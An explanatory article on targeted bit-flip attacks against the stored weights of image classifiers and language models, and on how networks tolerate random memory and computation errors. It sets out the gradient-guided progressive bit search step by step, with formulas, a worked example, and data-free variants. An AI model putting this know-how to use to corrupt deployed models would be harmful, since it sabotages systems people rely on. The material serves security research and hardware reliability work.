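# Targeted bit-flip attacks and the tolerance of random bit errors in neural networks

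## Weights as stored bits, and what one flip changes

A targeted bit-flip attack alters a trained neural network by changing a few of the binary digits, or bits, in which a computer's memory holds it. A bit flip turns a stored 0 into a 1 or a stored 1 into a 0. Memory also flips bits by accident, and many networks keep working after thousands of such accidents, which gave them a reputation for toughness. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, tested that reputation on ResNet-18, an image classifier whose weights fill 93,516,096 bits. Flipping 100 of those bits at random cost the network 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. Flipping 13 bits that a search had picked out took accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the score of blind guessing. (The 69.8% belongs to the network before rounding to 8-bit weights; the 8-bit version under attack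 scored 69.5%. The figure of 13 is the median of five runs.)

A neural network computes its output through many simple arithmetic steps. Each unit takes a list of numbers x₁ … xₙ from the layer before it, multiplies each number by its own weight, and adds the products: y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Most units also add a constant, called the bias, and pass the sum through a simple non-linear function. ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, which store nearly everything it learned in training.

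Accuracy is the share of test examples that the network labels correctly. The loss is a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the right answers, and it can change even when no predicted label does. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training computes the gradient on batches of examples and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can compute the same gradient and use it as a guide to the weight changes that would raise the loss fastest.

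### Integer weights

Engineers usually train a network with fractional numbers, then round its weights to small integers to save memory and energy. This rounding is called quantisation. In the scheme that Rakin and colleagues attacked, each layer has a step size Δ, equal to the layer's largest weight divided by 127, and memory holds each weight as a whole number of steps. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.635, the step is 0.005, and a weight of 0.025 becomes the integer 5.

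Computers write signed integers in a code known as two's complement. Eight bits, b₇ down to b₀, stand for

integer = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀

and the weight is that integer times Δ. In this code 5 is 00000101. Flipping the lowest bit gives 00000100, or 4, and the weight moves from 0.025 to 0.020. Flipping the top bit, the sign bit, gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, and the weight jumps to −0.615. The result is not −5, as the name "sign bit" might suggest. The flip subtracts 128 from a non-negative integer and adds 128 to a negative one, so a weight near zero lands at the far end of the layer's range, while a large weight such as 120 lands near zero, at −8.

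A single flip can change an 8-bit weight by only a limited amount. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) report that flipping the lowest bit changes the weight by one quantization step, while flipping the sign bit changes it by about the largest weight in the range. Because the largest weight also sets the step size, one outlier in a layer increases the effect of every flip in that layer.

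### Floating-point weights

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. The 32-bit version has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that spell a whole number e, and 23 mantissa bits that spell a whole number m:

value = (−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + m/2²³)

The number 0.02 equals 1.28 × 2⁻⁶, so its exponent field holds 121, or 01111001 in binary. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.02. Flipping the top exponent bit raises the exponent field from 121 to 249, which changes the value to 1.28 × 2¹²², or about 6.8 × 10³⁶.

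Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) worked out in *RangeGuard* how much a bit flip can change a number. A mantissa flip changes it by at most half its size, and even flipping every mantissa bit at once changes it by less than its full size. An exponent flip multiplies or divides the number by 2 to the power 2ᵖ, where p is the bit's position in the exponent, counted from zero. Flipping the lowest exponent bit therefore doubles or halves the value, and flipping the highest changes it by a factor of 2¹²⁸. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number, with almost no limit on the result, while flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number and can at worst bring the weight close to zero.

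Any floating-point number with a magnitude below 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit. Trained weights are nearly always in this range, so the most damaging flip, changing that 0 to a 1, is possible in almost every weight. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) add in *Terminal Brain Damage* that the next three exponent bits are already 1 in weights with magnitudes between about 0.00003 and 2, so flipping those bits only shrinks the weight.

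Two 16-bit formats are common in current models. Float16 has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits, and its largest finite value is 65,504. Bfloat16 keeps the eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format but has only seven mantissa bits, so it covers the same wide range with less precision.

| Format | Stored value | Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | 5 | lowest | 4 |
| 8-bit integer | 5 | second highest | 69 |
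| 8-bit integer | 5 | sign | −123 |
| 32-bit float | 0.02 | highest mantissa bit | about 0.028 |
| 32-bit float | 0.02 | lowest exponent bit | 0.01 |
| 32-bit float | 0.02 | sign | −0.02 |
| 32-bit float | 0.02 | top exponent bit | about 6.8 × 10³⁶ |
| float16 | 0.02 | top exponent bit | about 1,311 |
| bfloat16 | 0.02 | top exponent bit | about 6.8 × 10³⁶ |

### From a changed weight to a damaged network

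This arithmetic predicts much of a flip's effect on accuracy. Hong and colleagues flipped bits one at a time in 32-bit image classifiers and counted a flip as damaging if it removed more than a tenth of the network's accuracy. In one of them, AlexNet, they found 1,185,964 damaging flips from 0 to 1 and none from 1 to 0. The other four networks they compared showed the same pattern. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports that flipping the top exponent bit of a single 16-bit weight reduced the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers from 80% to under 0.5%.

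*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) finds a similar split in language models running in float16. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the model Phi scored 62.79 after a flip in the top exponent bit and between 80.46 and 92.89 after flips at other positions. The paper also ranks formats by how well models recover from a flip, with quantised integers first, then float16, 32-bit floats and bfloat16. The study injected faults into intermediate values during computation, not into stored weights, so the ranking is only indirect evidence about memory. The ranking fits the layout of the formats, since half the bits of a bfloat16 number are exponent bits.

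The damage from a bit flip depends on which weight it hits as well as how much that weight changes, so even a small change can be severe. Hong and colleagues argued that sign flips could not do severe damage because they change a typical weight by at most 2. But they had tested every bit position only on small networks for recognising handwritten digits; on larger networks they flipped only exponent bits to save time. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, later removed 99.8% of the accuracy of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, by flipping two sign bits.

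Choosing which bits to flip matters mainly in quantised networks. Rakin and colleagues found that flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly picked weight disabled a 32-bit ResNet-18, so an attacker hardly needs to search for a vulnerable bit in such a network. Rounding the weights to 8 bits removes this easy target, and the difference in effect between 13 chosen flips and 100 random ones appears only after that.

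A quantised network usually keeps a few numbers in a wider format. Biases, for example, are often 32-bit integers, so flipping the top bit changes the value by 2³¹ steps, compared with 128 for an 8-bit weight. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) flipped single random bits in each part of a quantised ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Flips in the high-precision numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median drop for the 8-bit weights was zero. In the image classifiers they studied, the 8-bit weights held up to 99.8% of the parameter bits, so a flip at a uniformly random position almost always landed where it did little harm.

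### Random errors and chosen flips

Research on bit flips compares two models of error. In the first, each stored bit flips independently with the same probability p, the bit error rate. To simulate this, Stutz and colleagues draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each bit and flip the bit if the number is at most p. They then measure the robust test error, the share of test examples that the network gets wrong with the errors in place, averaged over 50 random sets of bit errors. A network with N stored bits receives pN flips on average. For ResNet-18, 100 random flips correspond to a bit error rate of about one in a million, while a rate of 1% would mean about 935,000 flips.

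Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derived what such errors do to one integer weight. If the weight has B bits and stands for the integer w, the expected squared error, in steps, is

p(1 − p)(4ᴮ − 1)/3 + p²(1 + 2w)²

For 8 bits, the fraction (4ᴮ − 1)/3 equals 21,845, the sum of the squared values of the eight bits. The sign bit contributes 16,384 of that, or three quarters. At a flip rate of 1%, the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in a small weight is about 15 steps. Hardly any weights have an error near that size, since about 92% have no flipped bits and a few move by 128 steps.

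The average is even less representative for floating-point weights, because a rare exponent flip can outweigh everything else in it. Bacellar and colleagues had to exclude infinities and invalid numbers to get a finite result. They also warn that real faults can cluster, for instance when a whole line of memory cells fails, and may then do more damage than expected from independent flips.

The second model replaces the probability with a flip budget, the largest number of bits an attacker may change. The attacker chooses the bits whose flips raise the loss most. Stutz and colleagues allow at most one flip per weight, run their attack 80 times from different starting points and report the worst robust test error across the runs. Some papers reserve "targeted" for class-directed attacks, in which the chosen flips push inputs towards one particular output. In the wider sense, any attack with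 chosen flips is targeted, including one that only lowers accuracy.

Flips chosen by an attacker can do far more damage to a network than the same number of random flips do on average. For VGG16, another ImageNet classifier, Hong and colleagues estimated that 42.1% of the 32-bit weights cause serious damage when their top exponent bit flips. A single random flip hits a top exponent bit one time in 32, so they put its chance of causing serious damage at 1.3% or more. An attacker who knows the weights and can choose which bit to flip causes serious damage every time.

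There are roughly 10⁹⁴ ways to select 13 bits from ResNet-18, too many to try, so a reported worst case is only the worst that a particular search found. Although a successful attack proves that the damage is possible, researchers testing a defence cannot tell from a failed attack whether a better search would have succeeded.

### What the attacker knows

Most studies of chosen flips assume a white-box attacker, one who can read the network's weights and compute gradients. Rakin and colleagues also give the attacker a small batch of images, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 256 for ImageNet, but no training data and no details of how the network was trained. The images need no labels because the attack uses the undamaged network's outputs as labels and chooses flips that move the network's outputs away from them. The attack was slightly weaker with only 16 images. Galil and colleagues assume less. Their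 attacker can read and change the stored weights but has no data and, in the basic version of the attack, never runs the network.

To exploit knowledge of which bits matter, an attacker must be able to flip those bits. Hong and colleagues distinguish a surgical attacker, who can flip a bit at an intended location, from a blind one, who cannot control where a flip lands. Full knowledge of the weights does not raise the blind attacker's chance of success on VGG16, which stays at 1.3%. Studies that simulate chosen flips generally assume a surgical attacker, usually one who uses Rowhammer. Rowhammer is a memory fault in which repeated access to one row of cells flips bits in nearby rows. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that real memory would not let an attacker flip every chosen bit, but they deliberately assume it would, so that their robustness tests are too strict rather than too lenient.

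## How many random bit errors networks tolerate

Engineers began measuring random bit errors in neural networks to save energy. An accelerator, a chip that runs these networks, spends much of its energy moving data in and out of memory, and the power this takes falls with the square of the supply voltage. Below a certain voltage, some memory cells stop holding their bits reliably, and the bit error rate rises exponentially as the voltage drops further. Stutz and colleagues estimate from measurements of 32 memory arrays that running the memory at a lower voltage would cut its energy use by roughly 30% if the network could tolerate a bit error rate of 1%.

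Error-correcting codes, the usual remedy for memory faults, cannot cope with that many errors. The common kind repairs one flipped bit per 64-bit word, and at an error rate of 1% about 13.5% of words contain two or more. Stutz and colleagues describe two early designs that helped networks cope with errors. Minerva, which Reagen and colleagues presented in 2016, detected faulty reads and replaced them with zeros. EDEN, which Koppula and colleagues presented in 2019, trained networks on the error patterns of particular memory chips. Hong and colleagues cite an early result on random errors from Qin and colleagues, who found that errors in 2,600 of the 2.5 million parameters of a CIFAR-10 classifier reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%.

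Low-voltage errors only roughly fit the model of independent random flips. A cell that fails at one voltage usually fails at every lower voltage too, so the same bits go wrong each time. The pattern differs from chip to chip, and in one chip that Stutz and colleagues examined, the errors lined up along columns of cells. Averaging over many random sets of flips gives the expected result for an unknown chip, but the network's result on a particular chip may be better or worse.

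### Image classifiers with 8-bit weights

The 100 random flips that lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points were a light test, at about one flip per million bits. Stutz and colleagues tested much higher error rates on a CIFAR-10 network with 5.5 million weights, or 44 million bits at 8 bits each. They also compared several ways of turning weights into integers. The table gives the percentage of test images the network misclassified; random guessing would give 90.

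| Bit error rate | Expected flips | One range for the whole network | One range per layer | Robust quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.63 | 4.36 | 4.32 |
| 0.05% | 22,000 | 86.01 | 5.51 | 5.10 |
| 0.1% | 44,000 | – | – | 5.54 |
| 0.5% | 220,000 | 90.71 | 24.76 | 11.28 |
| 1% | 440,000 | – | – | 32.05 |
| 1.5% | 660,000 | – | – | 68.65 |

With the best scheme, 44,000 random flips raised the error by just over one percentage point, and ten times as many raised it by almost 28 points. The results also varied more at higher bit error rates, with the standard deviation across the 50 sets of random flips rising from 1.5 points at a rate of 0.5% to 9 points at 1.5%. The network's average confidence in its answers fell from 97% without bit errors to 78% at a rate of 1%.

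The choice of quantisation scheme hardly affects accuracy when the memory is free of errors, but it largely determines how well the network tolerates bit errors. If one range covers the whole network, a sign-bit flip in a layer of small weights changes a weight by far more than that layer's normal range. Giving each layer its own range, the usual practice, removes most of this damage at low bit error rates. The "robust quantisation" in the last column is the paper's own scheme. It fits the range to each layer's smallest and largest weight, stores unsigned integers and rounds to the nearest step, whereas the standard version drops the fraction. Rounding alone reduced the classification error from 17.00% to 11.28% at a bit error rate of 0.5%. The often-quoted figures of 5.54% and 32.05% therefore describe a network that used robust quantisation but was not trained to resist bit errors. With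 ordinary per-layer quantisation, the same network misclassified a quarter of the images at a bit error rate of 0.5%.

Networks tolerate fewer random bit errors on harder tasks. Stutz and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 with standard quantisation on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. A bit error rate of 0.001% raised the network's error by more than 7 percentage points. In a network of that size, this rate means only about 900 flips. The result is consistent with the loss of 0.6 points that Rakin and colleagues measured for 100 flips on full ImageNet, but it is harder to reconcile with the general claim that networks tolerate thousands of random flips.

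Galil and colleagues report a much larger number of tolerated errors. They flipped the sign bits of randomly chosen weights in 48 ImageNet classifiers, and in many of them 100,000 flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. But they also list 16 networks that lost at least half their accuracy at that number. Network size may explain part of the difference, because 100,000 flips affect 0.4% of the weights in ResNet-50 and about 4% in a network with 2.5 million weights.

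These were also sign flips in floating-point weights, which don't change a weight's magnitude and are among the less damaging memory errors. If 100,000 flips were spread evenly across all 32 bits of each weight, about 3,100 would hit top exponent bits, and the damage would be much greater.

### Floating-point networks

The top exponent flip that disabled the 32-bit ResNet-18 of Rakin and colleagues would not work on every weight, so they overstate the attack slightly when they describe it as working on any random weight. Hong and colleagues measured the share of weights that contain at least one damaging bit in 19 image classifiers. In 18 of them, the share was between 40% and 51%. For ResNet-50, it was 47.8% in a sample of 20,000 weights, so a top exponent flip in a randomly picked weight does serious harm about half the time.

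The share of vulnerable weights is close to half because of the activation function, the non-linear step that follows each unit's sum. Most of the networks used ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. When a flip makes a positive weight enormous, the sum usually becomes enormous too and affects every later layer. An enormous negative weight usually makes the sum hugely negative, which ReLU turns into zero, so the network still works but without that unit. Hong and colleagues checked this with PReLU, a variant that lets negative values through. With PReLU, 99.2% of the weights were vulnerable, against 50.2% in the same design with ReLU.

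Limiting the activations has the opposite effect. In AlexNet, replacing ReLU with ReLU6, which cuts off every output above 6, reduced the share of vulnerable weights from 47% to 3%. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) tested versions of a 32-bit network called a U-Net with sigmoid-type activations, whose outputs stay within fixed limits. Nearly all errors from flips of the top exponent bit came from weights with magnitudes between 1 and 2. The exponent field of such a weight is 01111111, and the flip fills it with ones, a pattern reserved for infinity and for invalid results known as NaN ("not a number"). Bounded activations can limit the effect of very large numbers, but they let NaN through.

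Hong and colleagues estimated that each random bit flip in VGG16 has a 1.3% chance of causing serious damage, which gives a rough idea of how little random error a 32-bit network can tolerate. If flips act independently, about 53 of them give an even chance of serious damage, and 100 give a 73% chance. VGG16 has about 4.4 billion bits, so 53 flips correspond to a bit error rate near one in 100 million. The 8-bit CIFAR-10 network withstood a rate of one in 1,000, about 100,000 times higher. The networks and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a gap that large is hard to explain by anything other than the number format. In the small MNIST networks that Hong and colleagues also tested, quantising the weights or reducing them to one bit each cut the share of vulnerable weights from about 50% to between 1% and 2%.

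Ko and colleagues injected random errors into one bit position at a time in three bfloat16 models: ResNet-50 and two Llama language models with about 1 billion and 8 billion weights. Errors in sign and mantissa bits had no significant effect until the rate reached 10⁻⁵, but errors in exponent bits caused catastrophic failures at 10⁻¹². At that rate, fewer than one run in a hundred would have a flip at a given bit position in any of 8 billion weights. The study also injected errors into activations, the intermediate values a network computes for each input, so most of the failures at the lowest rates probably came from those errors. At higher rates, errors in the lower exponent bits also became dangerous, causing severe losses in the smaller Llama at 10⁻⁸.

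The same division appears in image generation. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) put random flips into Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and compared its images with error-free ones using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure in decibels that is higher when two images are more alike. With faults in 1% of the stored numbers, flips in the lowest mantissa bits left the ratio near 27 decibels, while flips in sign and exponent bits lowered it to below 10. A 17-decibel drop means about 50 times as much squared error.

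Networks with one-bit weights, where a flip can only reverse one weight, are at the other end of the range. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) tested two such versions of BERT, a language model used to classify text. With 4-bit activations, the first version kept its accuracy up to a bit error rate of 5%. With 8-bit activations, it did so only up to 2%, and at 10% its accuracy was no better than chance. In the second version, a 10% error rate lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points with 8-bit activations, 7 with 4-bit and 3.7 with 1-bit. According to the paper, wider activations turn the same weight error into a larger change in the result.

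### Stored weights in language models

Average accuracy can hide rare but severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped random bits in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, at a bit error rate of 0.03%, or about 200,000 flips. The paper measured perplexity, which is the number of equally likely words the model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials, but in 26 of them (5.2%) it rose above 100, the paper's threshold for catastrophic failure. All the trials had the same error rate, so the difference came from which bits flipped.

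Larger models also tolerate random sign flips fairly well. Galil and colleagues flipped random sign bits in the first five transformer blocks (the similar layers stacked to form a language model) of three reasoning models and tested them on 50 mathematics questions. After 100 flips, Nemotron Nano 8B scored 92%, down from 94%, and Qwen3-4B scored 80%, down from 86%. Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 78% to 70% after 27 flips. Each question is worth 2 percentage points, so the models lost one to four correct answers. By contrast, a single random flip in a top exponent bit lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's score to 6%.

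*Not All Errors Are Equal* is a broader study, which ran three models on 13 tests and flipped one random bit per run in a 16-bit floating-point number. The bit was either in a stored weight, to represent a memory fault, or in an activation, to represent a computation fault. The study also varied whether the fault struck during prefill, when a language model reads the whole prompt, or during decoding, when it generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

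Flipping one bit of a weight during prefill lowered the average score on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, from 76.3 to 74.9, and on HumanEval, a programming test, from 42.4 to 38.2. These averages cover many runs, and one flip in 16 hits the top exponent bit, so a few ruined runs among many unharmed ones could explain losses of this size. Two flips in the same weight did somewhat more damage than one. Across all 13 tests, the model Phi averaged 65.5 without faults, 64.0 with one flip and 61.9 with two.

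The key-value cache, which stores the model's working record of the text so far, tolerated bit flips better than the weights did. Flips in the cache lowered ARC scores by between 0.23 and 0.78 points on average, but the effect varied widely between layers. Phi scored 82.5 with faults in the layer 8 cache and 73.3 with faults in the layer 9 cache.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, seem to tolerate flips better because a flip in an unused expert has no effect. In a mixture-of-experts version of Phi, a flipped weight during prefill lowered the ARC score by 0.7 points, about half the loss in the ordinary version. This advantage does not extend to the router, the small part that picks the experts, because one error there can send tokens to the wrong experts. In the tests of random sign flips, however, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also a mixture of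 experts, lost the most with the fewest flips. That could be chance, since the tests used only 50 questions.

### Errors during computation

A flipped weight affects every token the model processes until the computer reloads the weight. A computation error corrupts one intermediate result, or activation, and then disappears, although its effects may persist in the cache or in the text already written. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, this difference determined which fault did more harm. When the fault occurred while the model was producing its first output token, a wrong activation lowered the ARC score to 73.4 and a wrong weight lowered it to 75.8. On HumanEval, where the model writes a whole program, a wrong weight during prefill lowered the score to 38.2 and a wrong activation lowered it to 40.2.

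Faults late in decoding had little effect, partly because of how the tests were designed. In a multiple-choice test, the first token already contains the answer, so later faults cannot change the score. In a longer answer, a worked mathematics problem, faults at most steps did no harm, but faults at two steps reduced accuracy by up to 10%.

*ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied only computation errors, in OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. The models multiplied 8-bit integers and added up the products as 32-bit integers, and the errors flipped bits in those sums. Flips in low bits had almost no effect. The harm from flips in high bits levelled off wherever the chip converted the result back to 8 bits, since the conversion limits how large a wrong number can be. Errors during prefill did more harm than errors during decoding, even in summarising and arithmetic tasks that need long answers.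 Xie and colleagues attribute this to the cache, which prefill largely fills and every later token relies on.

The two studies disagree about which layers are most vulnerable. Xie and colleagues found earlier layers more vulnerable, though only slightly. *Not All Errors Are Equal* found that flips in most blocks left accuracy stable, while flips in the last three or four lowered it. For Phi on ARC the decline was only 1 or 2 points, and the study's scores are somewhat noisy. On BoolQ, for example, flips at one harmless bit position appeared to raise Phi's score from 84.0 to 92.9. The experiments also differed. Xie and colleagues put errors into every part of a block while the model read the prompt, which gives an early error more chance to spread. The other study made a single flip at the first output token, after the model had stored the prompt correctly.

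Both studies found that errors in the down-projection, the step that shrinks a block's widened list of values back to normal size, were especially harmful. *Not All Errors Are Equal* attributes this to the shrinking, which concentrates errors in fewer numbers. Xie and colleagues point to the normalisation step that follows, which divides a list of values by its standard deviation. One huge wrong value inflates the standard deviation, so the division pushes all the correct values towards zero. This second explanation also covers the attention block's output projection, which was just as sensitive even though it does not shrink anything in the models they tested.

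In these sensitive parts, a few large errors were enough to ruin performance, while many small ones did little harm. The other parts withstood both rare large errors and frequent small ones, and suffered most from errors of medium size and frequency. A bit error rate alone therefore does not predict the damage from computation errors, because the same total error can be harmless or ruinous depending on the size and frequency of the individual errors.

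Training shows the same sensitivity to exponent bits. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected faults into the matrix multiplications of a 60-million-parameter language model in one of every ten training steps. The faults flipped bits in registers holding 16-bit numbers with five exponent bits each. Flips in the two lowest exponent bits measurably raised the trained model's loss, and flips in the upper three produced invalid numbers. Flips in the sign and mantissa bits made no noticeable difference.

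## How an attacker finds the few bits that matter

Rakin and colleagues treat the choice of bits as an optimisation problem. Let B stand for all the weight bits of a network and B′ for the same bits after the attack. Given a batch of images x and the undamaged network's outputs t, the attacker looks for the B′ that maximises

L(f(x; B′), t) − L(f(x; B), t), subject to D(B′, B) ≤ N

Here f is the network, L is the loss, and N is the maximum number of bits the attacker can flip. D is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two bit strings differ. Flipping a sign bit counts the same toward N as flipping the lowest bit, even though it changes the weight more.

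There are too many combinations of bits to try them all. For ResNet-18, even testing each bit on its own would take 93.5 million runs of the network on the whole batch. In *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models*, Levy, Benedek and Sharif (2024) ran a reduced version of this test on 32-bit networks. They flipped the top exponent bit of each weight in turn, recorded the loss and restored the bit. This was feasible for a 50,000-weight network that classifies handwritten digits, but it took too much computation for VGG-16.

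Testing bits one at a time can also miss the most harmful set, because the flips that do the most damage alone do not always do the most damage together. In the small network, flipping the 35 top-ranked bits together removed 97% of the accuracy, while flipping the top 140 removed only 89%, leaving accuracy at about the level of blind guessing among ten digits. Levy and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to flips with conflicting effects on the loss.

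### Progressive bit search

Rakin and colleagues call their method progressive bit search. It builds the set one flip at a time and uses the gradient to skip nearly all the tests. The gradient normally gives one number per weight, and the chain rule of calculus turns that number into one per bit. Raising bit i of an 8-bit weight from 0 to 1 adds 2ⁱ steps of size Δ, except for the sign bit, which subtracts 128. So

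∂L/∂bᵢ = 2ⁱ · Δ · ∂L/∂w for the lower seven bits

∂L/∂b₇ = −128 · Δ · ∂L/∂w for the sign bit

A positive result means that the loss rises as the bit goes from 0 to 1, so a flip helps the attacker only if the bit is now 0. A negative result means that a flip helps only if the bit is now 1. The attack leaves all other bits alone. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of every bit from the batch of images.
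2. In each layer, take the bit with the largest gradient, ignoring its sign, among those whose flip should raise the loss. Flip it, measure the loss on the batch, and restore it.
3. Compare the measured losses across layers, and make the flip that gave the highest loss permanent.
4. Start again with the damaged network, until accuracy reaches the level of guessing or the budget runs out.

Rakin and colleagues report that the computation needed for one round grows with the number of layers times the number of candidates tested in each. With one candidate per layer, ResNet-18 needs about 20 trials per flip. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2021) report in *ZeBRA* that the whole search takes about 5 seconds for ResNet-18 and 21 seconds for ResNet-50 on a single graphics card.

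### A worked example

A network with four weights shows why the search tests its candidates before choosing one. Let the input be 1. The first layer computes h₁ = ReLU(w₁) and h₂ = ReLU(w₂), and the second computes a score y = w₃h₁ + w₄h₂. A positive score is the right answer, and the loss is −y, so the attacker wants the score as low as possible. Each weight is a 4-bit integer whose bits are worth −8, 4, 2 and 1, with a step size of 1. The weights w₁ to w₄ are 3, 1, 4 and 1, so the score is 4 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 13.

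| Weight | Layer | Value | Gradient of its sign bit | Value after the sign flip | Score after the sign flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 3 | 32 | −5 | 1 |
| w₂ | 1 | 1 | 8 | −7 | 12 |
| w₃ | 2 | 4 | 24 | −4 | −11 |
| w₄ | 2 | 1 | 8 | −7 | 5 |

All four sign bits are 0 and have positive gradients, so all four flips pass the rule. The best candidates are w₁ in the first layer and w₃ in the second. The gradient predicts that flipping w₁ will lower the score by 32, but the true drop is only 12 because ReLU cuts the unit's output off at zero. Flipping w₃ lowers the score by 24, as predicted. The search tries both flips and keeps the one in w₃. An attacker who relied on the gradient alone would have flipped w₁, and the network would still have given the right answer.

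The first flip made w₃ −4, so increasing w₁ now lowers the score. The sign bit of w₁ has a gradient of −32 and a value of 0, so the rule excludes it. The best candidate in the first layer is the bit of w₁ worth 4. Flipping it changes w₁ from 3 to 7 and lowers the score to −27. The best candidate in the second layer changes w₃ from −4 to −8 and gives a score of −23, so the search keeps the flip in w₁.

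Flipping the first round's two leading candidates together would have given a score of 1. With w₁ negative, its unit outputs zero, so damaging w₃, which multiplies that output, has no effect. Levy and colleagues saw this kind of conflict in their larger sets, and recomputing the gradients after every flip avoids much of it.

### How many flips the search needs

ResNet-18's median of 13 flips was typical of the 8-bit ImageNet networks that Rakin and colleagues attacked. They needed 17 flips to bring AlexNet's accuracy below 0.2%, and 11 each for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, they varied the precision and counted the flips needed to bring accuracy below 11%, close to the 10% that guessing gives. The table gives the lowest and highest counts in five trials, with the median in brackets.

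| Network | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 7–17 (10) | 8–13 (11) | 7–12 (7) |
| ResNet-32 | 8–31 (12) | 9–23 (12) | 10–17 (14) |
| ResNet-44 | 6–22 (11) | 13–17 (15) | 14–50 (15) |
| ResNet-56 | 16–22 (18) | 16–21 (17) | 9–24 (21) |

Lower precision did not consistently change the number of flips needed. The trials for each network differed only in the random sample of images, yet the count for 8-bit ResNet-32 ranged from 8 to 31. A search that takes the best flip at each step can commit early to one that leads to little further damage, and a different sample may lead it to choose different flips. In one trial on 4-bit ResNet-56, the search made 23 flips but changed only 21 bits, because it flipped one bit and later flipped it back.

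Park and colleagues repeated the attack 50 times per network and found it less dependable. They needed an average of 30.3 flips for 8-bit ResNet-20, and 26% of the trials across their CIFAR-10 networks failed to reach the target accuracy within 50 flips. They used 64 images where Rakin and colleagues used 128, and aimed for 10% accuracy instead of 11%, so the last percentage point may account for many of the extra flips. On ImageNet, they needed fewer flips than Rakin and colleagues, with a mean of 8.1 for ResNet-18 against the earlier median of 13. The figure of 13 therefore depends on the sample and set-up as well as the network.

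Progressive search suits integer weights better than floating-point ones. Levy and colleagues found that in 32-bit networks, flipping top exponent bits drives the gradients of the other weights to zero, which leaves nothing to guide a second round. They therefore choose all their flips in one go. For a top exponent bit, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂b = 128 · ln 2 · w · ∂L/∂w

so the attacker can rank the weights by the size of w · ∂L/∂w after a single gradient calculation. One flip chosen this way removed 87% of the small network's accuracy on average, against 88% for the flip found by testing every weight. Ranking all the weights together worked as well as going layer by layer.

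### Attacks that need less information

Later attacks drop one or more of the requirements of progressive search.

| Attack | Weight values | Images | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive bit search | needed | a batch of real ones | recomputed for every flip |
| Search with synthetic images | needed | made from the network itself | recomputed for every flip |
| One-pass sign flips | needed | one random input | computed once |
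| Weights-only sign flips | needed | none | none |
| Random flips in high-precision numbers | not needed | none | none |

Images made of pure noise cannot replace real ones in the search. When Park and colleagues tried random inputs on ResNet-20, every attempt reached the limit of 40 flips without success. Their solution uses batch normalisation, a step in many image classifiers that rescales the values between layers. A trained network stores the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those values at each such layer. Park and colleagues start from noise and adjust the pixels by gradient descent to reduce

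0.2 × (loss for a chosen label) + 0.1 × Σ [(μ′ − μ)² + (σ′ − σ)²]

where μ′ and σ′ are the statistics that the synthetic images produce, and the sum runs over the layers. The results look nothing like photographs, but they produce similar values inside the network and so give usable gradients.

With these images, the mean number of flips for 8-bit ResNet-20 fell from 30.3 to 10.5, and none of the 50 trials failed. But the comparison favours the synthetic images, because the attack makes a new batch whenever one fails, while the standard search kept whichever real batch it drew. The main results also used real images to check when accuracy had reached the target. When Park and colleagues used synthetic images for that check too, the attack tended to stop early, leaving average accuracies of 11% to 16% on CIFAR-10 and 1% to 12% on ImageNet.

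*BDFA* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021) built synthetic images in much the same way. Four flips chosen with them cut the accuracy of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, from 75.96% to 13.94% on average. After 30 flips, the attack using synthetic images had done slightly more damage to that network than the attack using real ones, but less in the other three cases tested. The widest gap was for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, where accuracy ended at 24.3% with synthetic images and 11.5% with real ones.

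Both methods depend on the statistics that batch normalisation stores. Many networks have no such statistics, including vision transformers, which are image classifiers built like language models. Galil and colleagues report that ten flips chosen with the synthetic images of Park and colleagues removed 45.8% of a vision transformer's accuracy, compared with 90.9% for the search with real images.

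### Choosing sign bits by weight size

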